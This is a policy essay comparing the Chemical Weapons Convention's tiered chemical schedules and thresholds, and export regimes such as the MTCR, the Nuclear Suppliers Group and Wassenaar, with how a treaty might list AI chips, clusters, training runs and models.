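# Designing AI equivalents of the Chemical Weapons Convention's tiered schedules

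## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals, and the AI terms needed

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical factories to inspection so governments can check on one another. States began signing it in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, collects member states' reports and sends inspectors.

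Many chemicals that could be used in a weapons programme also go into plastics, inks, medicines and shampoo, and inspectors could not watch every plant equally closely. The treaty's drafters therefore sorted the chemicals that worried them most into three lists, called schedules, with different duties for each. They added a looser reporting duty for sites that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any schedule.

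A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence would face a similar sorting problem, because the chips that could train a dangerous model also run customer-service software. Negotiators would have to decide which chips, computing clusters, training runs and models to list, what duties to attach to each list, and how to catch capable systems that fall below every limit. Export rules and national laws address parts of this problem, but nobody seems to have published a full set of AI lists modeled on the chemical schedules.

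### The ban reaches further than the lists

The ban in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* rests on a definition in Article II that names no chemicals. The schedules, though the best-known part of the treaty, are not the list of what members may not have.

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals by its action on living processes. A precursor is an ingredient that reacts at some stage to form a toxic chemical. Every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity;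 and law enforcement, including riot control.

A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. If an army loads the same chlorine into a bomb, the chlorine becomes a chemical weapon, though its chemistry is unchanged.

The condition about type and quantity matters because inspectors can measure quantity and use it to test a stated purpose. They cannot observe intentions, and a government with a secret weapons programme will describe it as research. But testing gas masks takes only a small amount of nerve agent, so that purpose cannot explain why a laboratory holds several hundred kilograms.

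A ban in this form also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but it gives inspectors no guidance on where to look. Almost any chemical plant holds something toxic, nearly always for a good reason, and a rule based on purpose does not identify the few sites worth inspecting among thousands.

### Three schedules for deciding what to check

The introduction to the schedules in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* says that they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical's schedule determines what its makers must report, when inspectors may visit and to whom a country may export it.

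Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors. Schedule 1 now has 16 entries, Schedule 2 has 14 and Schedule 3 has 17, but they cover far more chemicals than that because some entries describe a family rather than a single substance. Sarin, for instance, appears only as an example within a family of related nerve agents. According to an explanatory guide from the OPCW, family entries let governments control close relatives of a known agent without naming each one. A family can also include harmless or useful chemicals, so the drafters added exemptions. For example, one family in Schedule 2 would have included fonofos, an insecticide, but the entry excludes it by name.

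The annex also sets out guidelines for deciding which schedule a chemical belongs in. They come down to four factors for members to consider, with no scores or cut-offs: whether anyone has made or used the chemical as a weapon, how toxic it is, how close it is to a finished agent in the chain of production, and how much of it industry makes for ordinary purposes.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and that have little or no permitted use. A chemical can show that potential through a structure close to that of a listed agent, through its own toxicity, or by being the precursor used in the final step of making a listed agent. Sarin, for example, is a nerve agent that states developed as a weapon and that ordinary industry does not need. Some Schedule 1 chemicals do have permitted uses. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, a plain-language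 guide, mentions some that doctors use against cancer, and saxitoxin, a natural toxin that laboratories use as a reference when they test shellfish for poison. Members must normally give 30 days' notice before they send any Schedule 1 chemical to another country, but in 1999 they waived that wait for medical and diagnostic shipments of saxitoxin of 5 milligrams or less.

Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas that is also used in water-based inks, dyes and some resins. It is listed because of its place in the production chain, not because of its own toxicity. Under the guidelines, Schedule 2 is for chemicals that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities and that either pose a significant risk or are used in the final stage of making a listed agent.

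Phosgene is in Schedule 3, although its use as a chemical weapon might alone have put it in Schedule 1 with sarin. Manufacturers need it in bulk for polycarbonate and polyurethane plastics, and the duties of Schedule 1 would shut them down. The Schedule 3 guidelines cover chemicals that have been weapons, or might become weapons or important precursors, and that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. Hydrogen cyanide is there for similar reasons.

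The Convention's wording on toxicity also gets weaker with each schedule. The toxicity of a Schedule 1 chemical "would" enable its use as a weapon, that of a Schedule 2 chemical "could", and that of a Schedule 3 chemical "might". Applying these words takes judgment, so two reasonable governments could classify a borderline chemical differently.

### Thresholds

Within each schedule, the rules for a site depend on the quantity of chemicals involved. A declaration threshold is the yearly amount above which a country must report a site to the OPCW, and an inspection threshold is the amount above which inspectors may visit it routinely. The table gives the figures from the treaty's Verification Annex.

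| List | Activity that counts | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (e.g. sarin) | Production | 100 g per facility for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for protective work | None: inspectors may visit every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemical with a star (BZ, an incapacitating agent) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
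| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals (e.g. amiton) | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors (e.g. thiodiglycol) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (e.g. phosgene) | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes in one plant of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes in one plant of such a single chemical |

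Unlike the other schedules, Schedule 1 has a ceiling as well as thresholds. A member country may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. It must do most of its production at one small approved facility.

*Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes inspection thresholds as generally ten times the declaration thresholds. That is true for Schedule 2, but the ratio is below seven for Schedule 3, and the two thresholds are the same for bulk production of unlisted chemicals. The OPCW knows about sites that fall between the two thresholds but does not routinely visit them, which is a cheap way to monitor a large industry.

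Schedule 2 duties apply to users as well as makers, so an ink company that buys 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol and consumes it must declare its site and can expect inspections. Schedule 3 duties apply only to makers, so a plastics company that buys and uses 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical has nothing to declare for its site under that schedule. Schedule 2 covers a site if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next one. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the coming year count. Mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical generally need no declaration, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and the total weight large enough, to pose a risk.

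An invented plant site shows how much depends on the list. Suppose it makes 20 tonnes a year of one chemical and nothing else.

If the chemical is sarin, the site is illegal because it makes twenty times what the whole country may hold. If the chemical is thiodiglycol, the site is lawful, but its government must declare the site's location, which plant makes the chemical, how much it made and for what purpose. The site is also over the 10-tonne threshold for inspection, so inspectors can arrive on 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours, no more than twice a year. If the chemical is phosgene, 20 tonnes is under the declaration threshold, and the output appears at most in the national total that each government reports. If it is an unlisted organic chemical, the site has no obligations to the OPCW.

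If output at the same site grows to 100 tonnes, the thiodiglycol plant's duties don't change. The phosgene plant must now declare, but its government only has to report that output was between 30 and 200 tonnes, and no routine inspection follows. At 250 tonnes, the phosgene plant joins the pool of sites that the OPCW selects from at random for inspection. The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, states that these inspections come with at least 120 hours' notice and last up to 24 hours. The guide gives no time limit for inspections at Schedule 1 facilities.

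Export rules also loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Members may also send Schedule 2 chemicals only to each other, but for a wider range of purposes. A member may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a country outside the treaty if that country's government certifies that it will use them for permitted purposes and will not re-export them.

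### Novichok: unlisted and already illegal

The schedules did not change for more than twenty years. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how they were first changed. Accounts in the open literature had alleged that Soviet scientists worked on the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents more toxic than those on Schedule 1. None of the Novichoks was on any schedule.

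On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok against Sergey Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. In June a second incident with the same chemical killed one person. The British government told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was highly likely to be implicated, and accused it of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected every accusation. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that the chemical matched the one Britain had identified.

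The Novichok attack breached the treaty even though the chemical was on no list, as Chemistry World explained at the time of the amendments. So did the use of chlorine in Syria, which is not on the schedules either. Under the general purpose criterion, the attack was a breach because the Novichok was not being used for a permitted purpose. The duty to declare did not depend wholly on the schedules. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility includes plants that make any chemical, listed or not, that is suited to weapons and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year, though it excludes plants with a capacity below 1 tonne. A country that ran a Novichok factory in 2010 would therefore have had to declare it to the OPCW and eventually destroy it.

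On 27 November 2019 the member states approved two proposals that added the missing routine checks. These brought both Novichoks and a group of carbamate nerve agents under the declaration and inspection rules of Schedule 1 (Costanzi Research, *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*). OPCW (2019) set the changes to take effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after it had notified all members. That was two years and three months after the Salisbury attack, even though the attempted murder had made the matter urgent.

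According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, the United States studied the carbamates during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons, which is probably why the drafters left them off the original list. A list that relies on weapons history will tend to miss agents that never got past the laboratory.

Listing the Novichoks gave the OPCW the right to track lawful holdings of them. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration and inspection, so a comment in Chemistry World that inspectors monitor Schedule 1 stocks down to the milligram seems too strong. Listing also did not prevent the agents' use. In August 2020, two months after the amendments took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok. Kelle takes the poisoning as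 evidence of the limits of any list when the underlying ban is general, and recommends that members reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

AI may widen the gap between the lists and the ban. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a temporary working group of 15 experts that met through 2025, estimates that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. It cites an experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted to be very toxic. Most of these molecules may be hard to make, unstable or less toxic than predicted. Still, the lists took 23 years to gain their first new entries, and they were not designed to keep up with candidates generated this quickly.

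The group recommended that OPCW staff use similar tools themselves to map the chemicals that surround known agents and look for production routes that start from unscheduled chemicals. The aim was to find the blind spots in the inspection system before someone else does. This would help the OPCW decide what to list or watch next, but it would not change what is illegal, since the general purpose criterion already covers any of those molecules made as a weapon. The group also acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI as such.

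### The AI terms

The chemical lists measure quantities in kilograms and tonnes. AI lists would need their own units and categories, and a handful of terms cover most of them.

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. People count FLOP to measure the total work in a computation, much as they count tonnes to measure a factory's yearly output. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

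An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, a 2022 accelerator that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it compares only peak speeds, and chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data.

The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a trained model. Training is the computation that sets them. In outline, the computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about 116 days at full speed, and considerably longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

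Post-training is any training that changes a model's weights after the first large training run. Developers use it to turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, to improve its reasoning, or to make it refuse certain requests. It can take far less computation than the first run and still greatly change what the model can do.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it, without changing its weights. The same accelerators can do both training and inference, so counting a data center's chips is not enough to tell which one it is doing.

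Anyone who holds the weights can run the model or post-train it further without repeating the original training. The weights are a computer file that can be copied for almost nothing, whereas making a second 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol costs as much as making the first.

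## Weighing danger against ordinary commercial use

The guidelines for the chemical schedules name four factors. A history as a weapon, high toxicity and a late place in the production chain favor stricter duties, while heavy industrial use favors lighter ones. The schedules therefore classify chemicals by both weapons relevance and volume of legitimate use. Sarin is highly dangerous and has almost no legitimate use, while thiodiglycol falls in the middle on both counts. Phosgene has been used as a weapon but also has a huge market, and its commercial use outweighed that history, so it carries lighter duties.

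The argument for sorting things this way has three premises:

1. Governments can rank items by how dangerous they are.
2. Governments can measure how much legitimate use each item has.
3. The most dangerous items have little legitimate use.

If all the premises hold, strict rules disrupt little trade, because they apply to things that few people want to buy, and lighter rules elsewhere leave little danger unmonitored. A member country can accept a limit of 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals because its industry has no use for more. With AI, governments can probably manage the ranking, though it will go out of date, and they can do about half of the measuring. But the premise that dangerous items have small markets fails for AI.

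### Ranking danger

Sarin's toxicity does not change over time, whereas an accelerator's place on the danger axis depends, like a precursor's, on what someone can make with it and how many they hold. A single accelerator harms nobody, but enough of them can train a dangerous model.

Governments can still rank accelerators by speed, which anyone can compare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical ways to check on AI hardware, gives three reasons why so many proposals start with computing power. Large training runs need power-hungry buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations are easy to count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for halting the largest training runs worldwide, acknowledges that computation is only an indirect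 sign of risk. It favors computation over tests of dangerous capabilities because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

They also concede that training computation, unlike toxicity, becomes a less reliable measure of danger over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a run that looks harmless under today's limit may produce a dangerous model in a few years. They propose that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, for instance when a model matches its predecessors' performance with fewer resources. The chemical schedules went 23 years without a new entry, and an AI list left unchanged for that long would be useless.

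Ranking models means testing what they can do, and the companies that build them hold most of the evidence. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) states that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was hiring a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives to design such tests, and OpenAI had reportedly advertised a similar job. The OPCW could not make either company hand over the results. An international body rating a frontier model's danger would have depended largely on the developer's own account.

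### Measuring legitimate use

An inspector can compare an ink company's purchases of thiodiglycol with the ink it sells. A similar check is harder for AI accelerators because, despite excellent sales data, the data on how they are used are poor.

NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. About $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). This breakdown does not show how buyers use the chips, and NVIDIA does not report training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). NVIDIA also gave no shipment count or average price for its newest system. The chemical guidelines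 are based on quantity, but an outsider cannot convert this revenue into a number of chips, let alone work out how much of their use is inference and how much is training.

Data center operators have more information about how their computers are used. Ansari reports that software classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier would not tell an inspector whether the training was for a legitimate use, because training a large model is itself ordinary commerce. Chemical inspections mostly avoid this problem.

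Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest limiting the production of advanced chips with yearly quotas based on projected legitimate use, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled substances. But the number of patients limits the medical need for a painkiller, while demand for computing has no obvious limit. A regulator who based a chip quota on projected use would in effect be adopting the industry's sales forecast. NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that demand still exceeds supply, and the company raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%.

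### The most capable chips are the best sellers

NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-center equipment in the quarter, or about $1.2 billion a day. That was 110% more than a year earlier and 21% more than in the quarter to July. Its sales outside data centers came to $8.2 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which NVIDIA called the fastest product launch in its history. The company forecast total sales of about $130 billion for the following quarter, excluding any data-center compute sales to China.

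The saxitoxin waiver, by comparison, covers shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

Sarin's toxicity is of no use to a plastics maker, so its danger is unrelated to its commercial value. AI accelerators are both worrying and valuable because they do fast arithmetic at large scale, and every improvement that helps a bank's chatbot also helps a dangerous training run. Similarly, a model that is better at finding flaws in software is worth more both to the people who fix them and to the people who exploit them.

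Sales are imperfect evidence of use. They partly reflect what buyers hope to earn later, and NVIDIA supports some of the demand itself. It has $32 billion in agreements that let it share in the rental income of smaller cloud companies, and guarantees that could expose it to as much as $118 billion. Of those guarantees, $105 billion backs an Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A sharp fall in AI spending would change the picture on the legitimate-use axis, but even a market half this size would be worth more than $50 billion a quarter and would still rank far above sarin on that axis.

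### Six items on the grid

No government or published proposal seems to have placed AI items on such a grid. The table is an illustration, and a reasonable negotiator could place several entries differently.

| Item | Danger | Legitimate use | Nearest chemical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | Low for each card | Very wide | Unlisted organic chemical |
| H100 accelerator | Moderate, and high in large numbers | Large | Phosgene, loosely |
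| Rack-scale server | High | Very large by value, with few big buyers | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | None alone, but advanced accelerators need it | Large, mostly inside accelerators | Thiodiglycol, loosely |
| Small open-weight model | Usually low, though post-training can raise it | Wide and uncounted | None |
| Frontier model | High | Large | None |

A gaming GPU does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-center chip, but more slowly and with weaker connections to other chips. Strict obligations on gaming GPUs would burden millions of households and add very little safety. The risk comes from someone collecting thousands of them, so it makes more sense to regulate large quantities than to list each card.

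The H100's place in the table will change over time. Its rank among accelerators falls each time a faster one comes out, but its owner can train better models on it every year as methods improve. Phosgene has never posed this problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty that listed only the fastest current chips would drop the H100 even as it became more useful.

Rack-scale servers, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, join 72 accelerators in a single cabinet so that they work almost as one machine. They are the most worrying hardware on the list and among the best-selling. They are easier to monitor than their sales suggest because a few companies buy most of them. Blackwood names CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as cloud operators that already run the new racks. Hyperscale customers account for about 56% of NVIDIA's data-center revenue. The chemical industry, by contrast,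 spreads its production over thousands of sites.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator and feed it data. It can't train a model by itself, so the case for listing it, as with thiodiglycol, rests on its place in the production chain. But thiodiglycol is also used in ink, whereas high-bandwidth memory goes mostly into accelerators, so its legitimate use is nearly as hard to judge as that of the accelerators. The commercial sums are large. NVIDIA's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, though the figure does not separate high-bandwidth memory from other kinds.

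An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Nobody can count the copies, so regulators cannot place the model on the legitimate-use axis, and there is no equivalent of a chemical factory to declare. Most small models are harmless as released, but a user can change what one does by post-training it in private.

A company that makes plastic from phosgene must have phosgene on site, but a company can use a frontier model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights private. Governments could therefore put very strict duties on holding the weights while millions of people went on using the model, although these duties would not stop harmful requests.

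### Ban, license or monitor

Almost no chemicals are both highly dangerous and heavily traded. Phosgene comes closest, and the Convention could regulate it lightly because it is far less toxic than the nerve agents in Schedule 1. If negotiators applied the chemical rule to AI unchanged, the most powerful servers would fall into the lightest tier because their market is so large. They have three other ways to treat such items.

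A treaty could ban dangerous items in wide commercial use, or cap them so tightly that it amounts to a ban, as with Schedule 1. For accelerators, this would mean giving up a market worth over $100 billion a quarter, and few governments would sign. A ban on one use of an item is easier to imagine than a ban on the item itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a pause, would stop training runs above a compute limit but let chips below it continue other work, with production quotas as a further control.

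Licensing by use follows the general purpose criterion more closely, since the same chip is lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another. In the export system that Al Ramiah and colleagues sketch, officials would look at a chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the number requested. But a use can change quickly. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a state could update its software as soon as inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. An accelerator licensed for inference can likewise start training the same day. Checking quantity gives some protection, as it does with nerve agents, where testing gas masks justifies only small amounts. A firm that says it runs a chatbot for a regional bank cannot justify 50,000 accelerators.

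Schedule 3 relies on monitoring without limits. Owners report what they have, and inspectors may visit. This approach is cheap, and some of the tools for it exist. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as usable now, though they don't cover machines that firms own themselves or add up one customer's use across several providers. Whether monitoring is enough depends on how much time a warning leaves to act. A government that learns of diverted phosgene may still be able to act before anyone fills and fires munitions. A training run produces a file of model weights, and once that file leaks nobody can collect the copies, so monitoring would have to give notice before a run started.

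For the top of the grid, licensing looks like the best of these options, as long as it covers large clusters and large training runs, not single chips. At that scale there are few operators, their electricity use is conspicuous, and it is harder for them to keep lying about their purpose. For small numbers of ordinary accelerators, monitoring or less could be enough.

### Claims for the chemical model, and where they go too far

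Writers on AI treaties usually compare AI with nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces the habit to public figures such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A RAND report on precedents for AI governance compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not chemical weapons. Writers who do discuss the Chemical Weapons Convention tend to view it favorably.

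Al Ramiah and colleagues make the fullest case for comparing the control of computing power to the control of chemical precursors. They consider the analogy strong because both controls regulate an ingredient with many legitimate uses instead of waiting for the finished weapon. This similarity is the best reason to study the schedules, but the analogy leaves out how specific chemical precursors are. Inspectors know which agent thiodiglycol is used to make and roughly how much of it a weapons programme would need, whereas nobody can say which dangerous model a given stock of accelerators would produce.

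They also write that the system makes covert chemical programmes hard to hide, but the record is weaker than that. Britain accused Russia of concealing a programme for years. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013, and the OPCW suspended some of its rights in 2021 as a result. The Convention also lets a member demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, credit this power with a crucial role in the treaty's effectiveness. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), no member has ever used it, so although it may still deter cheating, its effectiveness is hard to show.

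Ansari says that each analogy with an existing treaty has significant limitations, but lists four for the nuclear analogy and none for the chemical one. At least one of the four also applies to the chemical analogy, since people can copy model weights but not uranium or sarin. Al Ramiah and colleagues do name a limitation, the difficulty of enforcing rules against powerful or uncooperative states. Neither paper discusses the difference between the markets for chemicals and AI, which seems more basic because it determines whether an AI Schedule 1 would contain anything.

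Part of the Convention's success may also have little to do with its design. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have widely renounced chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are more terrible. They argue that nuclear weapons are uniquely useful and chemical weapons are not, and that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little value. Many militaries think AI could decide wars. Timing may have mattered too. Uppsala University (2026) places the Convention in a short period, from the 1970s to the 1990s, when states built most of the independent inspection systems that exist, and finds that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight at all.

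Other work suggests that the grid lacks an axis for how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by this measure and by how deeply they reach into military and civilian life, which is close to the commercial axis. When the uses look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to trust an agreement. Chemical weapons are fairly easy to tell from civilian products, because a laboratory can distinguish sarin from shampoo. War on the Rocks applies the idea to biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents and the building around it may be full of trade secrets. It places frontier computing in the middle, because a cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide but an outside observer cannot easily tell what it is computing.

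AI is in one respect easier to regulate than chemistry, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Ansari notes that as of 2023, the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominated their production, and only Samsung and Intel also made them. Thiodiglycol production has no such bottleneck. Ansari expects the advantage to shrink as China builds its own chip industry.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

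Some critics would reject the grid altogether. Lamberth and Scharre set out well the argument that AI resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a weapon. Private companies develop it, it spreads easily, and people disagree about what counts as AI. A treaty against military AI in general, they write, would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization." On this view, a list of AI items is a category mistake, because no item on it is a weapon and most of the economy will soon depend on all of them.

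Their reply draws on treaties of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that regulated particular products of general-purpose technologies, including submarines and aircraft, which came from the engine, and poison gas, which came from chemistry. Some of those rules failed because of how armies and navies ended up fighting, not because governments could not define a submarine or spare civilian industry. Drafting mattered too, because the rule on gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, and Germany stayed within its letter by releasing chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind, whatever their power, and it has held so far.

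The reply doesn't fully address lists, because those early treaties didn't try to restrict chemistry or engines, and a tiered list of accelerators would restrict something closer to the engine than to the submarine. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it tracks ordinary industrial chemicals through ordinary factories. It can do this because it lists only a few dozen entries and sets thresholds high enough to leave most users alone. An AI treaty could likewise cover only the largest clusters and training runs, which are rare compared with AI as a whole. The general-purpose argument has little force against a list that narrow. It remains a good argument against listing gaming cards and small open-weight models, but the list would then not cover a dangerous system built from them.

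## Tiered lists in the missile, nuclear and conventional-arms export regimes

Governments have also sorted missiles, nuclear equipment and computers into tiers, mostly through groups of exporting countries that agree on a common list and apply it through their own export laws. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) sorts items mainly by performance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sorts them by whether they were designed for nuclear use. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and sorts these dual-use goods by their military importance. All three groups control exports but do not limit what a country builds or keeps at home, and they have no inspectors of their own.

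### Missiles: judging a system by what it could do

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and has 35 partner countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes it as an informal, voluntary arrangement. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) divides controlled items into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems and the specialized factories that make them. Category II covers everything else on the list, including propellants, gyroscopes, test equipment and complete rockets that reach 300 km only with a lighter load.

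Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever their purpose, and never approve exports of factories that make Category I items. They approve other Category I exports only rarely, and the exporting government must first obtain binding assurances from the recipient government and must take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only as stated. Governments consider Category II exports case by case.

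Because the regime sorts items by performance, a rocket that launches weather satellites belongs in Category I alongside a ballistic missile that does nearly the same thing. The partners say they don't want to impede peaceful space programs, but a civilian purpose does not remove the presumption of denial. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes nearly the opposite approach, since its ban depends on why someone holds a chemical.

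A rocket can usually carry a lighter payload farther, so a seller could advertise only a combination of payload and range that falls just short of the limit. The annex therefore requires governments to take account of this trade-off. Suppose a company advertises a missile as carrying 800 kg for 250 km. If the same missile could carry 500 kg for 320 km, it belongs in Category I.

The annex also defines range and payload in ways that make them hard to understate. Range means the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks on the most favorable flight path, counted one way for a drone. Officials ignore operating restrictions and radio-link limits, because a buyer could change those later. Payload means all the mass the vehicle carries apart from what keeps it flying. There is no formula for the trade-off between range and payload, so officials need engineering data and some judgment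 to assess it.

A system that contains a Category I item becomes Category I itself, unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate the item. The chemical rules similarly exempt most weak mixtures unless the chemical is easy enough to recover. An AI list could treat accelerators built into other products the same way. For example, it might exempt a chip inside a medical scanner if nobody could remove it or use it for something else.

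The wording of an entry matters as much as its numbers. In the missile regime's annex, an item "specially designed" for a missile has no other use, while "usable in" covers anything suitable, even if nobody adapted it for a missile. Neither wording would work well for AI, because a list of chips specially designed for training would exclude the many that also do inference, leaving almost nothing, and a list of chips usable for training would include gaming cards. An AI list would need a threshold for speed or quantity to determine which chips it covers.

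### Nuclear equipment: inspections as a condition of sale

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars its members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to countries without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can apply safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections the agency uses to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty did not list the equipment, so a group of exporting countries wrote a list.

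They did it without another treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), most of the countries sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, stating that they would follow two memoranda, which the agency published in September 1974. The letters amounted to unilateral declarations that each government would carry out through its own law. The memoranda became known as the Trigger List because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards, according to a United Nations background paper (2000). A recipient also may not re-export listed items to a non-nuclear-weapon country outside the treaty unless that country accepts safeguards on them.

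The Nuclear Suppliers Group now keeps its own Trigger List of items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Its condition is broader than the one from 1974, because the buyer must normally accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, not only on the imported goods. The *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) allow sales without such an agreement only in exceptional cases, when the goods are essential to the safe operation of an existing facility that is itself under safeguards. Contracts signed on or before 3 April 1992 are exempt. If safeguards become impossible and the buyer refuses other checks, the supplier can ask for the return of the goods and anything derived from them.

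A separate list covers dual-use items, such as machine tools and high-strength steel, which ordinary factories also need. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* dates the list to a 1992–1993 revision and puts it at about 65 items. Governments review these exports case by case, but a sale does not lead to inspections.

### Computers on the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 and has 42 members. Its dual-use list covers nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. Some of the listed goods also appear on a Sensitive List, and a smaller group on a Very Sensitive List. In the Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), the basic dual-use list fills nearly 170 pages, the Sensitive List eight and the Very Sensitive List four.

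A Wassenaar item can appear on both the basic list and a stricter one, whereas a chemical has only one schedule. Every listed item needs an export license in principle, though governments allow exceptions, and the stricter lists add further duties. An archived US government guide, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes items on the Sensitive List as militarily critical. It says that American exporters must report shipments of them to countries outside the arrangement so that the United States can share the information with other members.

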